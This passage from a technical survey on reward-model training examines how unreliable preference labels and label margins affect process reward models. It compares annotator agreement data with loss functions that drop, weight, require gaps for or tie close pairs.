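The 0.878 is less impressive than it looks, because removing judgments that disagree raises agreement in any dataset. Under the rules, the annotators behind every surviving pair must agree on the winner. Nobody could answer zero, so judgments on opposite sides of zero can lie within two points of each other only if all of them are −1 or 1. Three such judgments average to 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to zero, and the pair is removed. The final figure can therefore reflect disagreement only about how much better the winner is.

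The same arithmetic shows that the 22% were pairs where every annotator chose "slightly better" but they disagreed about which response was better. Pairs with an agreed slight preference made up another 33%, so annotators disagreed about which response was better in roughly two out of five of the closest pairs, even after the outliers were removed.

Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating, though. A developer who derived comparison labels from the ratings would have recorded all of these pairs as ties.

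It's unclear whether a tie option would help. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) allowed ties in comparisons of images, and annotators used them anywhere from never to 25.7% of the time. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some were calling ties where others could see a difference. But an annotator who can't tell and has to choose will produce a flipped label half the time.

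### Agreement by strength of preference

If slight preferences are less reliable, they should be reversed more often than strong ones when someone else judges the same pair, or when the same person judges it again. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, though none is as informative as one would like.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest and most heavily filtered dataset. It has over 40,000 pairs, collected with the same scale and the same filter on spread, and a reported kappa of 0.890. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used these data to test whether strong preferences are easier to reproduce. They set aside one annotator at a time, kept the cases in which the others agreed on a winner, and checked whether the annotator they had set aside chose the same one.

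| Average strength given by the other annotators | Agreement of the remaining annotator |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 100% |

The filter alone produces the two perfect scores. If the other two annotators gave an average strength of 2, at least one of them answered 2 or more, so even an opposing answer of −1 would be at least three points away. The dataset's creators had already removed every such case. The only disagreements that could remain were those in which two annotators chose "slightly better" for one response and the third chose it for the other. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures hold only where the other annotators agree, but the filter is a more serious limitation because it makes such a finding almost inevitable.

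*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has no such filter on its repeat judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" (73.9%), but in only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction but could be chance, because the samples are small. This scale did include "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie instead of a reversal. The researchers found slight preferences too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on the strong ones.

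Automated judges also match human choices less often when their scores for two candidates are close. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, compares an automated judge's scores with people's choices. When the judge's two scores were less than two points apart, the higher-scored version matched the human choice about half the time. When they were more than ten points apart, it matched 87.0% of the time. People agreed with one another on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one annotator had judged. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human agreement on long answers was substantially higher for three systems of clearly different quality than for six that included several similar ones.

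The word an annotator chooses also depends on training and habit. In the HelpSteer3 data, one annotation company's staff mostly chose "better", while the other company's staff gave more slight preferences, and their pairs most often had an average rating of zero. The second group judged multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so the responses they compared could really have been closer in quality. But a developer who treats "slightly better" as a fixed difference in quality may be picking up a difference between the companies' annotators instead.

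Human data of this kind are scarce for single steps. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) describes 57,239 human preference pairs for the individual decisions of simulated characters, but only one annotator judged each decision, so agreement can't be measured. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people marked errors in the reasoning steps of solutions to logic puzzles, and any two of them agreed 89% to 93% of the time. This is encouraging for score labels, but finding an error is easier than choosing between two valid steps. People can disagree even about what a step is for. When annotators for *AlphaDiana* (2026) sorted steps into six functions, such as planning and verification, two annotators agreed 63.2% of the time on average.

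### Four reasons to doubt a label

These studies mix several kinds of unreliability, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another. A good way to tell the kinds apart is to ask what would happen if the developer collected many more labels for the same pair.

| Source of doubt | Typical cause | Effect of many more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Too few rollouts | The estimates approach the true step values |
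| Careless judging | An annotator rushes or misreads | Careful annotators outvote the careless ones |
| Real disagreement | People want different things | The vote settles at a fraction, such as 60% to 40% |
| Systematic error | Most labels lean the same wrong way | The wrong verdict looks more certain |

Careless judging can affect any pair, including an obvious one, so a wide margin from a single annotator doesn't rule it out. Attention checks catch some of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgments because of failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior. Its returning participants each judged the same pairs twice, so their reversals can't come from disagreement between people, but they may be partly carelessness and partly honest uncertainty.

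When people genuinely disagree about which step is better, neither choice is a flipped label in the ordinary sense. If 60% of users prefer a detailed step and 40% a short one, a majority vote records only which step won. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the fraction of annotators who chose each response as a soft label. Such disagreement is probably less common for lines of algebra than for chatbot answers, although people could still differ over whether an elegant step is better than an easily checked one.

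Human annotators can also make systematic errors. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second response in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, but if the order of presentation caused the gap, it mainly affected close pairs. Systematic errors in rollout labels are often much larger, and they affect pairs that look clear.

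### Rollout labels depend on the model that completes the solution

A strong model may recover from a mistaken step, making the step look good, and a weak model may fail after a good one. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied both cases using the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first wrong step. They ran eight rollouts from each step and took the first step from which none succeeded as the model's estimate of where the error was.

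A guess that is too early means the model underestimated a correct step, and one that is too late means it overestimated a wrong one. Ding and colleagues compared these errors with how often the model solved the problem from scratch, which they call self-confidence. Underestimates were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. The stronger Qwen models' overestimates were concentrated on problems they usually solved, because those models could correct the mistakes they were given. The Llama models' overestimates were spread more evenly.

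With plain rollouts, 56.2% of the samples had noisy labels when Llama-3.1-8B completed the solutions, and 51.8% did when Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed them. The researchers' cleaning method reduced these rates to 19.1% and 29.4%, partly by leaving out problems that the model seldom solves.

The method also rescales the labels. If a model solves a problem with probability $SC$ and succeeds from a particular step with estimated probability $c$, the step's new label is

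$$\min\!\left(\frac{c}{SC},\, 1\right).$$

If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, a step with a success rate of 0.30 is rescaled to 0.75, because the chance of success has fallen by only a quarter. The rescaling applies to the steps just before the first apparent error, where hard labels are unreliable because the error may be placed too late. In a test with 100,000 solutions per version and additional supervision from a larger model, cleaning the rollout labels raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 52.5 to 60.8.

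This correction does much less for comparison labels. Two steps after the same prefix belong to the same problem, so the method divides both estimates by the same number, $SC$. If $SC$ is 0.40, estimates of 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.75 and 0.50. The same step wins, and the label margin grows from 0.10 to 0.25 with no new rollouts. If both estimates exceed $SC$, they both become 1 and the comparison becomes a tie.

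Ding and colleagues conclude that the model used to complete solutions should suit the difficulty of the problem. After almost any step, a very strong model will solve an easy problem and a very weak one will fail a hard problem. In both cases, the values of good and bad steps move closer together, which produces more near-ties. Estimates of values such as 0.98 and 0.96 fluctuate very little, but getting the flip rate down to 5% still takes almost 400 rollouts per step.

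*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. It also tried a correction in which a second language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly revised the step being labelled. If one did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step.

| Model that completed the solutions | Plain rollout labels | Corrected labels |
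|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% |

The percentages measure how often the labels agreed with the human ones. Larger models didn't reliably give better labels, and the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Xie and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts, but the labels stayed far from the human ones. If sampling noise were the main problem, more rollouts should have fixed it.

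Two of their examples show the effect on a trained PRM. In one, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 times 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In the other, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, and the same PRM scored the step only 40.3.

To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues train the PRM in several rounds. After each round, they replace a label with the PRM's own score if the two differ by more than a set amount. They argue that few wrong labels remain after the correction for repaired mistakes, so a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad prediction. But in the table above, about three in ten corrected labels still disagree with the human ones. The average ProcessBench score was 30.4 with plain labels, 44.3 with the correction and 57.4 after the repeated rounds. The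 higher scores suggest that the replacements helped overall, though a PRM that has learned a systematic error could also overwrite good labels.

Xie and colleagues want the PRM to predict correctness. If it should instead predict one particular model's step values, a mistake that the model always repairs is harmless. But the labels can be wrong if they come from one model and the PRM guides another. Suppose a weak model succeeds 55% of the time after a long calculation and 30% after a clever substitution, while a strong model succeeds 85% and 95% of the time. Even with unlimited rollouts, labels from the weak model would rank the calculation higher, although the strong model succeeds more often after the substitution.

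A wide label margin does not protect against errors of this kind. Suppose one candidate step contains a false claim that the completing model usually corrects, so its value is 0.90. The other step is correct but leads into algebra that the model handles badly, so its value is 0.30. With eight rollouts each, the correct step scores higher only about once in a thousand times. The expected margin is 0.60, larger than for A and C, so a filter that removes near-ties will keep this pair. Running more rollouts will only make the wrong label more consistent. To catch the error, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a judgement from a person or a second model that reads the step itself.

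## Ways to put the margin into the loss

The plain pairwise loss gives the unreliable label for A and B as much influence as the reliable one for A and C. A developer who has recorded label margins can use them in at least five ways: drop the close pairs, multiply the loss by the margin, subtract a required gap inside the logistic function, train towards a probability instead of a binary label, or count a close pair as a tie. These options treat close pairs very differently, though the terminology makes them easy to confuse. If nobody recorded margins, a model can infer weights instead.

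### Three quantities called "margin"

The label margin $m$ is how much better the winner is than the loser, according to a strength rating, a vote or a gap between estimated step values. It is part of the data, so training doesn't change it.

The model gap belongs to the reward model. It is the difference between the current scores of the two candidates,

$$\Delta = f(x,a^+) - f(x,a^-),$$

and it changes with every update.

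The required gap is a constant that the developer writes into the loss, which stays high until the model gap exceeds that constant. The required gap can be the same for every pair, like the term $\zeta$ in Li and Li's Process Q-value Model, or it can equal each pair's label margin, which is probably why people confuse the two.

Researchers use "margin" for all three, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check the formulas. Wang and colleagues, who collected HelpSteer2-Preference, use "Margin BT" for a loss that subtracts the label margin inside the logistic function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "BT with Margin" for a loss that multiplies by the label margin. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, uses "reward margin" both for the average model gap on test pairs and for a training setting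 of 3.0.

### How hard each loss pushes

Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. For the plain loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the derivative with respect to the model gap is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. Each update therefore widens the gap with a push of size

$$\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

The push is 0.50 when the PRM scores both candidates equally, and it fades towards zero as the preferred one pulls ahead.

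Suppose the PRM already scores the preferred candidate 0.5 higher in each of three pairs. The pairs have label margins of 1, 2 and 3, which mean "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Loss | Formula | Push, m = 1 | Push, m = 2 | Push, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drop pairs with m below 2 | same, for the pairs that remain | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
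| Multiply by the label margin | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Required gap of m | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The ratios within a row matter more than the absolute sizes, because a developer can scale every push by changing the learning rate. Multiplying gives the clearest pair three times the influence of the closest one. Requiring a gap gives it only about one and a half times the influence, and even the closest pair gets a harder push than under the plain loss.

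### Dropping close pairs

A threshold $\tau$ turns the loss into

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\Delta) & \text{if } m \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } m < \tau. \end{cases}$$

The filter removes a pair just below the threshold but lets a pair just above it affect the PRM as much as any other. A flipped label that passes the filter therefore does as much harm as it would without the filter. The filter also discards correct labels, which are the majority for A and B.

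Wang and colleagues tested a filter on pairs of whole responses. It removes the 10% of pairs whose annotators disagreed widely. When they put those pairs back, their best reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's judgment instead of the three most similar ones. This supports dropping pairs on which annotators contradict one another, but it doesn't test dropping slight preferences, because pairs with an agreed slight preference stayed in the data throughout.

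### Multiplying the loss

With the loss $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$, the push is $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. For whole-number margins, this has much the same effect as including the pair in the dataset $m$ times. Doubling every margin changes only the overall size of the updates, so the developer only has to choose the ratios between the margins.

A close pair still trains the model toward its label, even if the label is wrong, but with less weight. When the margin is an estimated difference in step values, noise also makes close pairs look further apart than they are. A and B, for example, have true values of 0.60 and 0.50. With eight rollouts each, the absolute difference between their estimated values averages 0.21 over many batches, including ties, which is about twice the true difference. For A and C, the average is about 0.50, close to the true difference. The pair A and B therefore gets about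 42% of the weight of the pair A and C, although its true difference is only 20% as large.

Weighting also does little to reduce the influence of wrong labels for A and B. Without it, 31% of the untied labels have the wrong winner. These labels tend to have slightly smaller margins, so weighting lowers their share only to 26% of the pair's total weight. Multiplying by the margin mainly reduces the influence of close pairs as a group.

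### Requiring a larger gap

The required-gap version comes from the developers of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, as Wang and colleagues note. It subtracts the label margin from the model gap:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(m - \Delta).$$

The curve has the same shape as the plain loss but sits $m$ units further to the right. Under the plain loss, the push falls to 0.05 once the model gap reaches 2.94. With a required gap of 3, that happens only at 5.94. A required gap therefore changes where learning stops, or nearly stops, since the push never quite reaches zero. (It does in the loss that Chen and colleagues used for their step-level value model, which is exactly zero once the preferred step leads by the required gap.)

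In the Bradley–Terry model, the model gap is the logarithm of the odds that the preferred candidate wins. A gap of 3 therefore corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, while a required gap of 10 would correspond to odds of 22,000 to 1. The words "much better" don't indicate which of these an annotator means.

It may seem that a small required gap protects the PRM from unreliable close pairs, since it requires so little of them. But a required gap of 1 is still a demand to separate the candidates by more than the plain loss would. Suppose the labels of A and B are wrong 31% of the time. Under the plain loss, the pushes from right and wrong labels balance at a model gap of 0.79, which corresponds to a 69% chance that A wins and so matches the labels. With a required gap of 1 on every label, they balance where

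$$0.69\,\sigma(1-\Delta) = 0.31\,\sigma(1+\Delta),$$

at a model gap of about 1.35, or a 79% chance. The PRM becomes more confident about A and B than its training data justify. To leave close pairs as they are under the plain loss, the developer would have to give them a required gap of zero.

The two losses also differ in how they correct mistakes. This table shows the push for a pair with a label margin of 3 at different stages of learning. A negative model gap means the PRM currently ranks the pair in the wrong order.

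| Model gap | Plain | Required gap of 3 | Multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

With a required gap, the push on a pair can't exceed 1, however large the margin. The plain loss already pushes nearly that hard on pairs that the PRM gets badly wrong, so a large margin has almost no effect on them and mainly affects pairs that the PRM already ranks correctly. Multiplying the loss by the margin instead adds most to the push on serious mistakes and little once the PRM has learned the pair.

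Wang and colleagues prefer multiplying for a related reason. At a model gap of 1 and a label margin of 3, the required-gap loss is 2.13 and the multiplied loss is only 0.94. They worry that a high loss on a correctly ranked pair could push the reward model away from its correct prediction. Judging by the table, this is unlikely for the pair itself, because both losses always widen the gap in the right direction, and at that point they push almost equally hard (0.88 and 0.81). A required gap could still do harm indirectly, by using the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly.

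### Training towards a probability

The plain loss treats the verdict as certain. A developer can replace it with a target $t$, the probability that the first candidate is better:

$$L = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the first candidate's score minus the second's. The derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - t$. Training widens the gap while the PRM's predicted probability is below the target and narrows it when the prediction is above. The loss is smallest at

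$$\Delta = \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Unlike the previous three options, this one can tell a PRM that it has separated two steps too far.

For two steps with estimated values $p$ and $q$, Luo and colleagues' target is $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q)$, where a draw between single rollouts counts as half a win. The pushes below are for the three pairs in the running example, using values estimated from eight rollouts and a model gap of 0.5.

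| Pair | Target | Push at a model gap of 0.5 | Gap at which training settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.56 | 0.06, narrowing the gap | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.69 | 0.07, widening it | 0.79 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.13, widening it | 1.10 |

Rollout noise does less harm here than under the other options. The target is a linear function of the estimated values, and the loss is a linear function of the target, so errors in the estimates average out over many similar pairs. If a developer repeatedly ran eight rollouts from A and B, the target for A would average 0.55, the same as the target computed from the true values. In some batches B would have the higher estimated value, but usually by a small margin, so the target would favor B only slightly.

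With plain comparison labels, the errors don't average out in this way. The PRM learns how often A beats B when each gets eight rollouts, which is 69% of the time, excluding ties. With more rollouts, that rate climbs towards 100%, even though the steps haven't changed. A model gap learned from plain labels therefore partly reflects how many rollouts the developer ran. A filter on the label margin would spoil the averaging, because it keeps the batches in which luck exaggerated the difference.

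The target is not quite consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the gap between A and C to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the table, the two smaller gaps are 0.25 and 0.79, which add up to 1.04, but the gap between A and C is 1.10, so the PRM can't match all three exactly. The discrepancy is larger for steps with more extreme values.

The other weakness is that the target barely separates two poor steps. With values of 0.05 and 0.02, the target is only 0.515, although the first step succeeds two and a half times as often. Discarding the draws would raise it to 0.72. The lower target suits a search that can abandon both steps and continue from another branch. If the search must continue from one of them, the PRM should favor the first more strongly.

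When people supply the comparisons, the share of votes can serve directly as the target, so three votes out of five gives 0.60. Strength ratings such as "slightly better" don't convert directly, because the developer has to decide what probability each one stands for. Luo and colleagues didn't train a PRM on the same pairs with plain verdicts, so their experiments don't show how much the softened targets helped.

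### Counting close pairs as ties

The simplest way to use a tie is to set the target to 0.5. The derivative is then $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5$, so training pulls the two scores together whichever is higher. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the derivative is 0.12.

A tie can also be a third outcome with its own probability. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, another paper on generated video, use a version with a constant $k$ greater than 1:

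$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \log k), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log k),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{first wins}) - P(\text{second wins}).$$

When the two scores are equal, the probability of a tie is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. Cheng and colleagues set $k$ to 5, which makes that probability 67%.

For a pair with a winner, minimizing $-\log P(\text{first wins})$ is the same as using a required gap of $\log k$, or 1.61 here. At a model gap of 0.5, the push is 0.75, twice that of the plain loss. For a tie, the loss pulls the model gap towards zero. The strength of this pull is the difference between the two winning probabilities, which is 0.14 at the same gap. The label margin only affects which pairs the developer calls ties, so a barely decided pair gets the same required gap as an obvious one.

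Cheng and colleagues compared this loss with the plain one on two video benchmarks. On VideoGen-RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.2% with tied pairs included and from 85.9% to 86.6% without them. The gains on GenAI-Bench were larger, from 56.4% to 59.9% with ties and from 76.7% to 78.4% without. The improvement on pairs without ties suggests that the model learned more from the ties than how to recognize them, though the required gap may also have contributed.

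Two candidates with the same label aren't necessarily equal. Lian and colleagues asked annotators only whether each video passed or failed on a given quality, such as whether people's bodies looked deformed. Five annotators agreed more often on these judgments than on direct comparisons (77% against 55%). The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones, and treated two passing videos as a tie with a target of 0.5. They left out pairs of failing videos because one can be much more deformed than the other.

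The table compares three versions. The last two columns are quality scores (higher is better) for videos from a generator trained with each reward model.

| Ties in the training data | Accuracy of the reward model | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Two passes or two failures | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Two passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

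Accuracy hardly differs, but the generator did clearly better when the ties were only between passing videos. The researchers say this is because the plain loss doesn't limit how much scores can vary among good videos. Training on those scores then pushes the generator toward whatever quirk earns the highest ones, and ties between good videos bring their scores closer together.

The comparison changes several things at once. The version with passing ties had 150,000 pairs that the plain version lacked, and the version with both kinds of tie had another 150,000 and also used a three-outcome loss. So the ties between failing videos plausibly caused the harm, but this is not certain.

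To decide whether to treat two passes as a tie, Lian and colleagues ask whether the shared label means that the candidates are equally good or only that both passed a threshold. Hard rollout labels for steps show only that both passed a threshold. In the running example, A and C both get the label 1, although their values are 0.60 and 0.10. Treating them as a tie would train the PRM to score them equally despite one of the largest differences in the data. Human labels that mark two steps as correct are safer to treat as ties, provided the PRM is meant to predict correctness and not the chance of success.

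### The comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the plain, required-gap and multiplied losses on the same human judgments of whole responses. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a layer that outputs a single score and trained the model for one pass over 6,766 pairs, starting once from the ordinary language model and once from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and its overall score is the average of four category scores.

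| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Required gap | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Multiplied | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Rating model | Required gap | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
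| Rating model | Multiplied | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Multiplying came first overall from both starting points. The rating model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only multiplying improved on that. The researchers suggest that multiplying makes the best use of the strength ratings and is less sensitive to annotation errors, because these are more common in slight preferences.

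These differences are small, and the way the researchers selected results makes them less certain. They tried three learning rates for each loss. In each run, they evaluated up to four checkpoints on RewardBench and reported the one with the highest score. Every figure in the table is therefore the best of several scores on the test itself, which favors a loss whose scores fluctuate more.

A check for overlap between the training and test data gives some idea of the noise. The researchers removed 42 prompts, out of about 10,000, that shared a phrase with RewardBench and retrained their best setup. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Removing so few prompts probably wouldn't matter much by itself, so repeated runs may differ by roughly 0.4 points. A score of 92% on 2,985 prompts also has a standard error of about half a point. The 1.2-point advantage of multiplying from the first starting point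 is therefore suggestive, while the 0.3-point difference between the plain and required-gap losses from the second starting point means little.

The category scores are less consistent than the overall scores. Reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming, is the category closest to what a PRM does. There the plain loss did best when training started from the language model and worst when it started from the rating model. The mathematics prompts also have a flaw, described by Wang and colleagues in the paper on the later HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. Correct solutions put the answer in a box, while incorrect ones put it after the heading "Answer", so a reward model can tell them apart by their format.

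The choice of loss made no clear difference when Wang and colleagues trained a language model directly on the pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the reward model's score with the change in the language model's probability of a response. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the plain, required-gap and multiplied losses gave scores of 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of almost three points.

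### What later work did with the result

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used the multiplied loss to train their conventional reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference, citing the 2024 comparison. The best scores among these models on two harder tests were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, achieved by different models. The main experiments vary the training data but not the loss, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the weighting. The same paper stops using RewardBench, the benchmark on which the loss was chosen, because the top models exceed 95% on it and because it has flaws like the one in the mathematics prompts.

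Multiplying the loss by the margin also makes a pair's weight depend on its annotators' rating habits. If the annotators of the multilingual prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference marked more preferences as slight only because they were more cautious, the multiplied loss gives multilingual pairs too little weight.

The reward model INF-ORM was trained with steeper weights. GPT-4o rated each preference as slight, medium or strong, and the pairs were weighted 1, 3 or 10 accordingly. With equal numbers of each at the same model gap, the slight preferences would supply only 7% of the total gradient, compared with 17% for weights of 1, 2 and 3.

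*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests these weights on conversations in which a language model plays a character. Its weights come from labels that mark each response as good, normal or bad. A pair gets a weight of 1 if both responses have the same label, 3 if their labels are neighboring, and 10 if one is good and the other is bad. Each score below is the average of four measures, including how often the reward model's top choice among five to ten responses was a good one.

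| Training data for a 7-billion-parameter model | Plain loss | Weights of 1, 3 and 10 | Ratings tied to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play only | 63.5 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| Role-play and general conversations | 66.3 | 67.9 | 70.2 |

The weights helped in both cases, by 0.7 and 1.6 points. But three of the four measures depend on the same kind of good, normal and bad labels that set the weights, which gave the weights an advantage. The general conversations had no such labels. If they all had a weight of 1, the weighting would also have shifted the training towards role-play, which the test measures.

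The reward model in the last column uses the same labels differently. It predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and training steers good responses towards 7 to 9 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. It did better than the weighted loss on both datasets. One possible reason is that weights discard the level of quality, since a pair of good responses and a pair of bad ones both get a weight of 1.

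More influence for clear pairs isn't always an improvement. Cheng and colleagues had some pairs in which a real video beat a generated one and others in which both videos came from the same generator. They found that a reward model could learn the first kind from superficial signs, and that it then became worse at judging the second. Their remedy was to cap the model gap on the easy pairs. With $\mu$ for a running average of the model gap on the difficult pairs, the loss on an easy pair is

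$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\Delta, \mu)\bigr).$$

Once the model gap on an easy pair exceeds $\mu$, the loss stops widening it. Accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench rose from 62.2% without the cap to 72.2% with it, a much larger change than any of the weighted losses above produced.

This only partly conflicts with the results for multiplying, because a wide margin means different things in the two datasets. In HelpSteer2-Preference, it means that people strongly preferred one response. In the video data, it means that the two videos came from different sources, so the reward model can easily learn to recognize the source instead of judging quality. Steps could have a similar problem if the rejected ones came from a weaker model with a recognizable style.

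### Margins between single steps

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, applied a required gap to single reasoning steps. They trained a language model to prefer better steps instead of training a PRM, so the model gap comes from probabilities, as in DPO. Let $h$ be the logarithm of how much training has raised the probability of the preferred step, minus the same quantity for the rejected step. The loss for a pair with the same prefix is

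$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta h - \gamma\,[V(a^+) - V(a^-)]\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the partial solution after each step, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Yi and colleagues use an existing PRM's scores for $V$. The required gap is therefore larger for pairs with a larger difference in value, and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary DPO on steps.

In the derivation, $\beta h$ is the difference in total expected reward, including the reward expected after the step. The Bradley–Terry model applies only to the reward of the step itself, so the difference in future value has to be subtracted.

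Suppose the two steps have values of 0.90 and 0.30, and $\gamma$ is 1. The required gap is then 0.60. Yi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $h$ has to reach 6 to meet it, which means the ratio of the preferred step's probability to the rejected step's has to grow by a factor of about 400. At the start of training, $h$ is zero, so the push on $\beta h$ is $\sigma(0.60)$, or 0.65, compared with 0.50 for ordinary DPO.

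Yi and colleagues also drop every pair whose PRM scores differ by 0.5 or less, because they consider smaller differences too noisy. A near-tie like A and B would never enter the training data. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the remaining differences are between 0.5 and 1, and with $\gamma$ at 1 the initial pushes range only from 0.62 to 0.73. The required gap therefore distinguishes only modestly between the remaining pairs, which are all clear already. Yi and colleagues report better mathematical accuracy with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but their full recipe also includes two stages of training on whole solutions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the required gap alone.

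PRInTS, the reward model for search agents, provides some indirect step-level evidence for multiplying. Its average over three benchmark results rose by one point when pairs with a small label margin got less weight. But PRInTS learns by reinforcement learning, and the weight applies to its reward for ranking two steps correctly, not to a logistic loss. A one-point gain on three results is also too little to settle whether a PRM trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would benefit.

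## Estimating reliability when no margin was recorded

Many preference datasets record only which candidate won, so a developer who wants to weight the pairs has to estimate how reliable each label is. The estimate can come from reward models that are already trained, from the model in training, or from a small set of trusted labels.

### Votes among trained reward models

An existing reward model can score both candidates, and the preferred candidate's score minus the rejected candidate's can stand in for the missing label margin. A large positive difference supports the label, and a negative one contradicts it.

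A single reward model's gap depends partly on chance in its training, so *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) averages the gaps of ten. All ten learned from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which people chose between two chatbot replies. Only the order of the training examples differed.

The average gap was below zero for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models' average scores contradicted labels they were trained on. Other averages were close to zero. For example, the average gap was 0.0027 for a pair in which a user asked for help with a running routine and both replies only asked what kind the user wanted.

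To check the estimates, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 judge them in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 95.6% of the pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps.

They also sorted the training data by gap into ten equal parts and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two parts did worse than chance on held-out human labels, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest two parts made the models trained on them much better.

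This is good evidence that many of the labels with negative gaps are wrong, but some may reflect a different standard. HH mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so an annotator who wanted a helpful answer could reasonably reject a refusal that most others preferred. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share a bias toward certain kinds of reply. Averaging ten models reduces the random variation between training runs, but not the errors that all ten learned from the same data.

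### Margins computed during training

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, needed no extra models. They computed a required gap from each training batch. If $\mu$ is the average model gap in the batch, the loss for a pair is

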